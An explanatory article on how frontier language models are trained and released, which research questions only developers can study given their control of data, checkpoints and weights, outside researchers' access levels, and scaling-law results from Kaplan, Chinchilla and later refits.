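# Research on language-model capabilities that only the developer can run, and whether to publish it

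## How a frontier language model is built, and what each stage leaves behind

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A small number of companies train the most capable ones, called frontier models. The company that trains a model, its developer, keeps most of the data and training records private, and often the model too. Some questions about where a model's abilities come from, and when in training they appear, can't be answered without those materials. Researchers outside the company then have to wait for the developer to run the study and publish it. People disagree about whether it should publish, because a result that helps the public judge what is coming may also help a competitor build a stronger model.

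It is easiest to see what these materials are by following one model from start to finish. Frontier developers don't publish enough to allow this, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, does. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of building the Olmo 3 family. Even the larger Olmo 3 model is far smaller than a frontier model, but the stages follow the same order that OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives for the company's own models. Developers first train a predictor on a very large body of text, then use further training and prompting to bring out what it can do.

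### Data and trial runs

The Olmo team began with web pages, academic PDFs and computer code. Software splits such text into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and a model takes in and produces text one token at a time. After cleaning, the team had 9 trillion tokens. It drew a training set of about 5.9 trillion tokens from these, choosing how much of each kind of text to include and repeating some of the better documents. This choice of sources and proportions is called the data mixture.

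The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with the input text in a fixed pattern of multiplications and additions to make a prediction. People also call the parameters weights, especially when referring to the file that holds them. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes, and a simple approximation gives it:

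training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: about two to make the prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four to compute how to change each parameter. The larger model has 32 billion parameters and processed 5.5 trillion tokens in its main run, which works out to about 10^24 operations.

Developers avoid using that much compute on an untested recipe. The Olmo team tested its data choices on models with at most 1 billion parameters, trained on at most 100 billion tokens. By the same formula, each of these runs took less than a thousandth of the full run's compute. The team settled the whole recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the large one. Small models often do no better than guessing on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so their scores may not show which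 of two data mixtures is better. The team therefore measured how much probability a small model gave to the correct answer, which can improve well before the model gets anything right.

At commercial developers, preparation of this kind takes most of the research compute budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the runs that produced released models took 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. The estimates have wide error bars, and they count dollars rather than operations, which matters because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Even so,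 most of the money goes into work that outsiders rarely see, including ideas that failed. Denain and Wu also note that a competitor who learned what works could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost, which gives developers a reason not to publish what they learn.

### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's weights slightly. It repeats this process trillions of times.

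The loss is the penalty for a poor prediction. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text runs "The cat sat on the" and the next token is "mat". If the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 2, and represents the number of equally likely options the model was in effect choosing between. If the model had given "mat" a probability of only 0.1, the loss would be 2.30 and the perplexity 10. For a longer text, perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, which is also called log-perplexity. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, for example, have an average loss of 1.50 and a perplexity of about 4.5.

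Developers measure loss on text held out of training, since a model could do well on its training text by memorising it. The loss depends on which text they choose and how it is split into tokens, so losses reported by different companies are not necessarily comparable.

The loss falls steeply at the start of training and then ever more slowly. Engineers watch this loss curve to see whether a run is going well. They also fit formulas called scaling laws to the losses of small runs to predict the loss of a large one. Ettinger and colleagues print the curves for both sizes of Olmo 3. Frontier developers typically treat such numbers as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

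The main run of the 32-billion-parameter model took about nine and a half days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024 of them, including crashes and restarts. In two short stages that followed, the team trained the model on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material with a lot of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and on long documents so that it could handle longer inputs. Throughout training, the software saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. A developer who has kept them can later test when an ability appeared, or restart training partway through with different data.

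The result is the base model, which has a great deal of knowledge and skill but little training in how to behave as an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as if the text were a page of exam questions.

### Post-training

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. For Olmo 3 Think, the team did this in three steps. It first trained the model on examples of good answers with the reasoning written out. It then used pairs of answers, one better than the other, to teach the model to favour the better kind. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt (for example, by checking a mathematical answer or running code), and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training leaves behind the example answers, the problem sets, the scores, which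 are called reward signals, and a checkpoint from each step.

Post-training took about nine days, much of it spent repeating steps with different settings because, as Ettinger and colleagues admit, its theory is less developed. Its effect can be large. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 43.8 and the later Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2. The team tested the two models under different conditions, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much post-training added, but it shows why a finished model's score is a poor guide to how good its base model was.

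Separating the two contributions requires the base model and preferably the data as well. Open research on reinforcement learning has mostly used models whose developers disclose neither the pretraining data nor the data from the later, smaller stages. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if the test questions were already in that hidden data, rewards given for the wrong reasons can raise scores as much as correct rewards do, and the researcher may mistake recall for an effect of the training method. The Olmo team removed overlaps between its reinforcement-learning problems and its earlier training data, which it could do only because it had both.

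### Testing and release

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. On AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1%, while Microsoft AI (2026) reports 97.0% for its MAI-Thinking-1. Developers also use benchmarks to guide their work on a model, which risks tuning the model to the tests. To limit that risk, the Olmo team set four benchmarks aside and did not run its base models on them until after release.

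Besides the tests with published scores, Microsoft AI built internal safety benchmarks, which it used to guide training, and had people deliberately try to make the model misbehave (red-teaming). Some developers let invited testers, such as government institutes or specialist firms, try a model before its public release. Everyone else gets much of their information from the system card, a document the developer publishes, usually at release, that describes the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. The developer largely decides what goes in, so coverage is uneven. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no criteria for disclosure. On average, they met 62% of the criteria on capabilities and 24% of those on risks.

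Once a model is in service, its use produces records of what people ask, how often, and where the model fails. In 2023 none of the ten developers published any form of usage report. Outsiders can now learn something about usage from other sources, though the developer keeps the complete logs. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a public tool for exploring ChatGPT usage that draws on metadata from 8.3 million messages.

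### Who sees what

The kind of release determines how much of this material outsiders can see. People can send text to a closed model and read its answers, but the developer keeps the weights. Anyone can download the final weights of an open-weight model. For a fully open model, the developer also releases the data, code and checkpoints. The table shows the widest group that normally sees each item, though some developers depart from this pattern.

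| Item | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | Developer | Developer | Everyone |
| Results of trial runs | Developer | Developer, apart from selected results | Everyone, in part |
| Loss curves | Developer | Developer, with exceptions | Everyone |
| Checkpoints from during training | Developer | Developer | Everyone |
| Base model | Developer | Everyone, for some models | Everyone |
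| Reward signals and post-training data | Developer | Developer | Everyone |
| Model before release | Invited testers | Invited testers | Invited testers, if any |
| Complete test results | Developer; invited testers see their own | Developer; anyone can run new tests | Everyone, in large part |
| Selected scores, and the system card if there is one | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Finished model, as a service | Paying users, often with a limited free version | Everyone | Everyone |
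| Final weights | Developer | Everyone | Everyone |
| Usage records | Developer | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

Developers of closed models have long withheld details of how they build them. Bommasani and colleagues point out that in its own report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, its training compute or how the company put its data together. Outsiders estimate some of the missing figures. Epoch AI lists the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as 1.6 × 10^25 operations, a low-precision figure that it inferred from the model's benchmark scores. The estimate is reasonable for a rough ranking, but it can't be used to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because it was derived from those scores.

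Open weights let researchers do much more, including train the model further and examine its internal workings, but they show only the end of the development process. Alibaba, for instance, released Qwen 3 32B without its base model. Open models can also be expensive to run. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Release* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, not including the servers.

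Fully open models let researchers study training itself. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tests the order in which abilities appear, using about twenty checkpoints from each of nine models, none larger than 13 billion parameters. Researchers still have few such models to choose from. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) relies mainly on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, which the researchers believed was the best model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints to follow training. More are being released. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a 16-billion-parameter model with checkpoints from every major stage.

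All of these are small by frontier standards. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, nearly 500 times the figure for Olmo 3. The Olmo team's 1,024 chips would need about fifty years to complete it at their pretraining pace. The team put the cost of its own 56 days of training and evaluation at $2.75 million, excluding earlier research. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the trend holds, an organisation that can afford to repeat one of today's frontier runs in two years' time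 will by then be behind the frontier by a factor of 25 in compute.

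## What makes a study possible only for the developer

Outside researchers lack compute, which money can buy, but they lack other things too. A group with a few million dollars could repeat Olmo 3's training run because the Allen Institute published the data and code. The same group could not search Claude's training data at any price unless Anthropic agreed. When people say that only the developer can run a study, they may mean that outsiders lack the money, the developer's permission, or something else, and the remedy depends on which.

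### Four reasons

Sometimes outsiders lack the material the study is about, such as the training data, the checkpoints or the base model. An outsider with enough money could train and study a similar model, but the results might not hold for the original. A contract with the developer can give outsiders access if the developer still has the material. If nobody saved the early checkpoints, even the developer would have to train the model again to get them.

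In other cases everything is public, but outsiders can't afford to use it. This often happens with the largest open-weight models. A grant or free computing time solves the problem.

Timing also limits outsiders, who can usually study a model only between its release and its retirement. Before release, they need an invitation from the developer, and their access may be brief. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that two invited testers, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such tests. Outsiders can wait for the public release, but by then the developer may have a better model. Eventually the developer retires the model. For example,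 researchers compared two versions of GPT-3.5 in 2023, but OpenAI's service no longer offers either, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

The last reason is that outsiders may lack permission to run the study. The developer of a closed model sets the terms on which people may use it, and even open weights can come with conditions, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes of Meta's Llama models. A contract can grant permission, but it may also require secrecy. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, propose giving trusted researchers sensitive details on condition that they don't pass them on, and admit that this could limit what the researchers can publish. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, point out that whoever controls access can in effect veto outside scrutiny.

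The reasons often overlap, but distinguishing them is useful. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists access to datasets, access to models and the supply of compute as separate problems. Outsiders could run most of the studies of closed models that only the developer can run now, if the developer agreed. The main exceptions are studies that would also take up a large share of the developer's chips or staff. A contract could cover those too, but the developer would have to give up capacity it wants for its next model.

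### Levels of access

Bucknall and Trager, working with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorted access to models into five groups. The most basic is sampling, which means sending a model text and reading its replies, sometimes along with the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. Three others are fine-tuning the model (training it further on the researchers' own examples), inspecting its internal calculations, and changing those calculations. The fifth is access to the model's training data, its checkpoints, facts about how the developer built it, and related models of different sizes.

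Charnock and colleagues built their 2026 taxonomy for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They distinguish three factors: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have. Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals and some fine-tuning, and white-box access adds a full view of the internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues combine the three factors into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

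| Level | What evaluators can do | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompt the model, its checkpoints and versions without safety training; read its reasoning; switch off safety filters | Broad topics in the training data; the standing instructions given to the model; short statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
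| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune on any data; see token probabilities; change how the model picks tokens | How the developer ran its own tests; settings used in the live service | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | View and change internal calculations; fine-tune towards an objective of their own | A detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

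Charnock and colleagues think frontier developers could offer AL2 now. AL3 is more of a proposal, since in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Developers have some reason to be careful, because token probabilities alone can let a skilled outsider work out parts of a model's architecture. To reduce the risk, a developer can run outsiders' experiments on its own servers, so the weights never leave, or have the evaluators work on site.

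These levels suit tests of a finished model better than research into where its abilities came from. Even at AL3, evaluators couldn't retrain the model on different data. The levels also leave out interviews with the staff who built the model. An evaluator has to go inside the company to conduct those, as the non-profit METR has done at Anthropic.

### Six kinds of study

In a training ablation, researchers change or leave out one ingredient, such as all the computer code in the training data, and train the model again to see what difference it makes. At full scale this takes the data, the training code and the compute for another complete run. Outsiders can run ablations on small models and extrapolate, but they miss any effect on abilities that small models don't have, because a model that can't do a task at all won't get worse at it. An outsider could run a full-scale ablation of Olmo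 3 for something like the $2.75 million that the original training cost. Developers also avoid full-size experiments, so their advantage here is smaller than it first appears. But a frontier developer has the results of many trial runs, some probably larger than any an outsider could afford.

Tracing an ability to training data means finding the documents the model learned it from. This requires the data itself and often also checkpoints and the gradients that show how training on a document would change each weight. An outsider who suspects that a closed model learned to solve chemistry problems from chemistry papers can fine-tune an open-weight model on such papers and see whether it improves. If it does, the papers can produce the ability, but the closed model may still have acquired it some other way. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that a worrying behaviour was hard to interpret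 without the training data. The model might have learned it directly from the data or generalised from something else it had learned. A developer could help without handing over its data by answering a limited number of queries about whether a given text is in it.

Researchers follow an ability across checkpoints by running the same test on each one, as outsiders have done with small, fully open models. Outsiders can also compare successive releases of a closed model, but these may differ in size, data and post-training, any of which could explain a new ability. Checkpoints would be fairly easy to share. Charnock and colleagues assign them to the lowest of their access levels, since outsiders can prompt a checkpoint through the same kind of interface as a finished model, without seeing its weights. The obstacles are permission and the cost of running old copies.

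Test contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions are in the training data, so that a high score may reflect memory. The developer can search its data for the questions. An outsider's best option is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. If the model does worse on the new ones, it may have memorised the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. Token probabilities help a little, because a model that has memorised a question may assign a much higher probability to its exact wording than to a paraphrase. The developer's search will miss paraphrases and translations unless it covers those as well.

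Some researchers study activations, the intermediate numbers that a model calculates between reading its input and making a prediction. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which raising the values of three units inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reverses the meaning of its output, replacing "truth" with "lie". This kind of work needs the weights, or an interface to a machine that holds them. Outside researchers can use open-weight models instead, but the largest are hard to run. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory, or at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each.

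Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built two tools to get round this. With NNsight, a researcher writes a short program specifying which activations to read or change. The software turns the program into a list of operations and sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded on shared machines. NDIF carries out the operations while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher requested, so many people can share one copy of a model. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among its models, and access keys are free. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the service uses publicly supported research computers in the United States. Public money has largely removed the cost barrier for this kind of study, but only on models with open weights, and the results are not direct evidence about the internals of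 closed models.

The hardest study for an outsider is one that measures how much a model speeds up its developer's own research. It requires the unreleased model, the people who use it, and records of how they worked with and without it. Outsiders can run experiments with released models on public research tasks, or rely on figures that the developer chooses to publish. The experiments leave out the newest model, the company's internal tools and the problems its staff work on, and outsiders can't check the published figures without the records behind them. More money would hardly help, because outsiders would still need the developer to give them access. Even with access, a clean comparison would be difficult, since it might require some staff to work without their best tools.

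### Cases near the boundary

Much of the problem is access, as fully open model families show. With the Allen Institute's OLMo, or Pythia from the non-profit EleutherAI, outsiders can attempt the first five kinds of study without asking anybody. Cost still matters if the study involves retraining, and it is uncertain how far the results carry over to frontier models trained with hundreds of times as much compute. Even a full-scale ablation of OLMo is small-scale for someone who wants to understand Grok 4. Open weights alone give outsiders much less. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which argues for open release, concedes that nobody can fully reproduce a model's training without the datasets and the code.

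Outsiders can run some studies that change a closed model, even though they can't see inside it, if the developer offers fine-tuning through an interface. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes OpenAI's version, which let users upload a file of up to 512 megabytes, choose a handful of settings, and watch the loss and accuracy during training. At about four characters a token, a file of that size holds around 130 million tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion in Olmo 3's training set. That is enough to find out whether a model can learn a task from examples, but the interface doesn't show what changed inside the model or let researchers try their own training methods.

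Working for a developer gives a researcher privileged access only to that developer's models. Nvidia's researchers, for example, cut Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 model from 8 billion parameters to 4 billion. Nvidia trains its own models and has plenty of chips, but Meta hadn't published Llama's training data, so Nvidia's researchers were in the same position as a university group on any question about where Llama's abilities came from. Their one advantage is that they can run a similar test on Nvidia's own models, with full records, and see whether the result looks plausible.

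### How access shapes research

Bucknall and Trager looked at 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023. Of the 37 by researchers at private firms, 26 studied only models built by the researchers' own organisation, compared with 1 of the 18 academic papers. Ten of the academic papers used open models, five used a developer's interface and two used a mixture. A third of the papers that evaluated models relied only on a developer's interface, while none of the 25 papers on models' inner workings did.

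The sample leans towards industry because Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and then added papers that cited them. The overall share of research done on in-house models therefore means little. The contrast between company and academic papers is more informative, but it could still reflect what each group likes to study, so their interviews with twelve researchers are useful. Seven of the twelve, all academics, said that access often determined which projects they pursued. Seven also mentioned emergent abilities, which appear in larger models and not in smaller ones, as hard to study from outside. One gave the example of telling a model that *x* and *y* stand for certain words and then continuing the conversation using the letters. The largest closed models did this easily and the open ones of the time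 struggled, so it was unclear whether the mechanism was worth looking for in the open ones.

Missing information also leads to mistakes. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to its training on human feedback and learned after publication that the model had apparently never had such training. Another team decided not to compare two OpenAI model families because it couldn't tell whether they differed in one respect or several.

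Miller and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined a larger set of papers from 2019 to 2024 and found 258 that used open models in ways that required the weights and 137 that used closed models. About 67% of the open-model papers fine-tuned a model, 27% examined its internals and 27% compressed it. Of the closed-model papers, 129 came from the main sample, and all of these used prompting and none fine-tuned a model. The team searched separately for the other eight, which fine-tuned OpenAI models through the company's interface.

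These figures show that open weights allow a much wider range of work. Of the eight broad uses in the study, five were possible only with the weights, two mostly needed them, and one, prompting, worked equally well without them. The figures can't show that researchers prefer open models, because Miller and colleagues deliberately left out papers that only prompted open models.

Even when strong models are open, researchers often study weaker ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open models. Of those published after February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Much stronger open models were available by then. The team suspects that the cost and engineering effort of running them deterred researchers. NDIF is meant to reduce both.

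### Whether closed models can support reliable conclusions

In March 2026, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues went further in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, arguing that closed models, as developers now offer them, are generally unsuitable for evaluating, comparing or explaining language models. They gave three main reasons.

A closed model may change without notice. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's results on a test of identifying prime numbers changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A researcher who doesn't know exactly which version gave an answer can't say what the result applies to. A developer could fix this by letting users choose an exact version, promising to keep it available and giving them reason to trust the promise. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no developer that did all three.

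Users of a closed service also deal with a whole system, of which the language model is only one part. The system may include hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If it does well at arithmetic, the calculator may be the reason. Outsiders can measure how well the product performs, but they can't attribute the result to the model.

Closed services also withhold information that some tests need. To find out whether a model has learned a rule of grammar, researchers compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and an almost identical incorrect one. If the service returns only text, they have to ask the model which sentence is right. This instead tests whether the model can answer questions about grammar, and it tends to favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

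Open weights solve most of these access problems. Researchers can keep using the same version of the model, run it on its own and see all the probabilities. Research on why a model behaves as it does may also need the training data, the checkpoints or several training runs that differ only in their random starting point.

Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported performance alone is not a good reason to choose a closed model, even for research on the strongest abilities. The claim that only closed models have those abilities depends on comparisons with closed models, which are unreliable for the reasons above. The paper does accept closed models for showing that a system can solve a problem, provided people can check the solution, because that result holds whatever the system's version or hidden parts. Closed models are also the right choice for studying how products affect the people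 who use them.

The reply works well against someone who picks a closed model because it tops a benchmark, but it is weaker when the research is about an ability that no open model has. Switching to an open-weight model would normally make the study more reliable, but here the model would lack the ability being studied. A single checkable success on the closed model can establish that the ability exists, and repeated attempts make it unlikely that the success was luck. But outsiders can't explain the ability, because they can't tell whether it comes from scale, training data, post-training or a tool attached to the model. For that, they need the developer to run the study or give them enough access to run it themselves.

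## Scaling laws: how loss falls with model size, data and compute

Scale is easier for a developer to study than the other possible sources of an ability, because the developer can train the same kind of model at many sizes, keep everything else the same and see how the loss changes. Developers fit scaling laws to the results and use them to decide how large a model to build and how long to train it, since they can usually afford only one attempt at each of their largest runs.

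### From small models to a prediction

The developer first trains a series of small models with the same architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside the model) and data mixture, varying only the number of parameters and training tokens. It then fits a curve to the models' final losses and extends the curve to predict the loss of the model it wants to build.

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters reaches a loss of 2.83 and one with 1 billion reaches 2.38, a drop of 16%. If the loss follows a power law, every tenfold increase in size lowers it by the same 16%, so a model with 10 billion parameters should reach about 2.0. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the three losses lie on a straight line. In practice, researchers fit the line to many more models, because each measurement is slightly off and a small error in the slope leads to a large error in the predicted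 loss far from the data.

An outsider who has only the finished model has one data point, and many different scaling curves would fit it. Several sizes of an open-weight model provide more points, but these can still be hard to interpret. If the developer trained every size on the same number of tokens, the losses don't show how much a larger training set would have helped. If it changed the data mixture between sizes, the differences in loss may have little to do with scale. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitting a scaling law usually requires a family of models with the same architecture and training distribution. Training such a family is expensive, and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto note in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that this has limited the use of scaling laws. A developer that releases its best model's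 weights but holds back the small runs therefore keeps most of the evidence about scaling to itself.

### OpenAI's power laws

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They left out of the parameter count the tables that turn tokens into numbers (embeddings), because the trends were cleaner without them. They found three power laws, one for each thing that might hold a model back:

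- loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and data is plentiful
- loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens and the model is large
- loss = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050, where C is the training compute in operations and the developer spends it in the best way

The large constants depend on how the software splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how quickly loss falls with scale. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Using ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.89. Each further 11% reduction therefore takes another tenfold increase in compute, but some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The model's shape, such as whether it was deep or wide, had very little effect on the loss.

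Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the amount of compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model 5.4 times larger, train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens, and stop training well before the loss levels off. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, and of several later large models.

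### Chinchilla

Two years later DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, reached a different answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best size in three ways. In one, they trained each size of model for four different lengths and looked for the size with the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. The losses for one budget form a valley, since a very small model can't learn enough and a very large one uses up the budget before it has seen enough text. They also fitted a formula to the final losses:

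L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can be certain of the next word in ordinary text.
- A / N^α is the penalty for having a model of limited size. A sets how large the penalty is, and α how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B / D^β is the penalty for training on limited data. B and β play the same roles.

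Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws without E, which predict that loss keeps falling toward zero. They knew this couldn't continue indefinitely, but saw no flattening in the range they tested. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), researchers still base their use of scaling laws in pretraining on the formula with E.

All three methods led to roughly the same conclusion, that model size and data should increase in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. By this standard, most large models of the time were much too big for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, DeepMind trained a new model, Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters of its own Gopher model, over four times as many tokens and about the same compute.

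The published fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Putting both models into the formula gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Training compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size penalty (406.4 / N^0.34) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
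| Data penalty (410.7 / D^0.28) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Almost all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from its short training. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raised its loss by 0.03, while its extra data lowered it by 0.09. Chinchilla's compute budget was 17% higher by the simple compute formula, but this explains little of the gap. If DeepMind had used the extra compute to train Gopher for longer, its predicted loss would have fallen by only about 0.01.

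### Why the advice differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the weights at each step. Developers usually raise it briefly at the start of a run, then lower it gradually until the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model, planned for about 130 billion tokens. When they measured a model's loss partway through, it was higher than it would have been if the schedule had been planned to end at that point, so they underestimated what a model could learn from less data.

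That explanation was reasonable but mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's method with public data and changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. Before any changes, the best model size on one of their two datasets grew as C^0.84, close to OpenAI's result before OpenAI adjusted it for batch size. Counting the compute used by the model's last layer, which OpenAI had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71, and shortening the warmup lowered it to 0.60. Giving each run its own learning-rate schedule, as Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested, lowered it only to 0.57. Instead tuning the learning rate, the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates) and one other setting for each model size lowered the exponent to 0.50, matching the Chinchilla result.

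These choices distorted the results most for the smallest models. The last layer, which was left out of the compute count, accounted for about 10% of the compute of the larger models in the study and about 90% for the smallest. An error that affects mainly one end of the series changes the slope of the fitted line, which the developer then extends to a model hundreds of times larger.

Porian and colleagues, who worked mainly at universities, settled a disagreement between two leading developers without training a model with more than 901 million parameters. They could do this because both developers had published their methods in detail. Porian's team also released its own data, code and checkpoints.

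### How the two models compared

Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on most tests. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. It did better on 51 of the 57 subjects and worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many researchers, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four. On RACE-h, which uses reading-comprehension questions from school exams, it scored 82.3% to Gopher's 71.6%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it scored 43.6% to Gopher's 29.5% with no examples in the prompt.

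These differences are large for a predicted gap in loss of 0.05 or 0.06. The formula did not predict how large they would be or which subjects would get worse.

The comparison is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its training, but it can't confirm the exact formula. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at this scale and none at intermediate scales. Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), which improved its results, and a slightly different tokeniser and data mixture. It was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on its lower loss on public text collections and more on tests such as MMLU, where they thought leakage was less of a concern. They also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly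 at high compute. If it does, following their own advice would still make large models too big.

Developers now often train well past Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. The larger Olmo 3 model, for example, trained on about 170 tokens per parameter in its main run. Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but that budget excludes the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained for longer can be cheaper overall if many people use it.

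### Checking a fit from a plot

Hoffmann and colleagues printed a chart of their training runs but didn't publish the numbers behind it. At Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered many of them from the chart itself. Each run appeared as a coloured dot, whose position gave the model's size and training compute and whose colour gave its loss. The team converted the paper's PDF into a format that stores each dot as a separate object, read off the coordinates and colours, and matched them to the axes and the colour scale. The scale had only 256 colours, so the losses were accurate to about 0.01. The vertical axis had no tick marks, which made the model sizes slightly uncertain too. The team recovered 245 runs out of more than 400. It dropped five with unusually high losses and fitted the same formula to the other 240:

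| | Published fit | Epoch AI's fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.4 |
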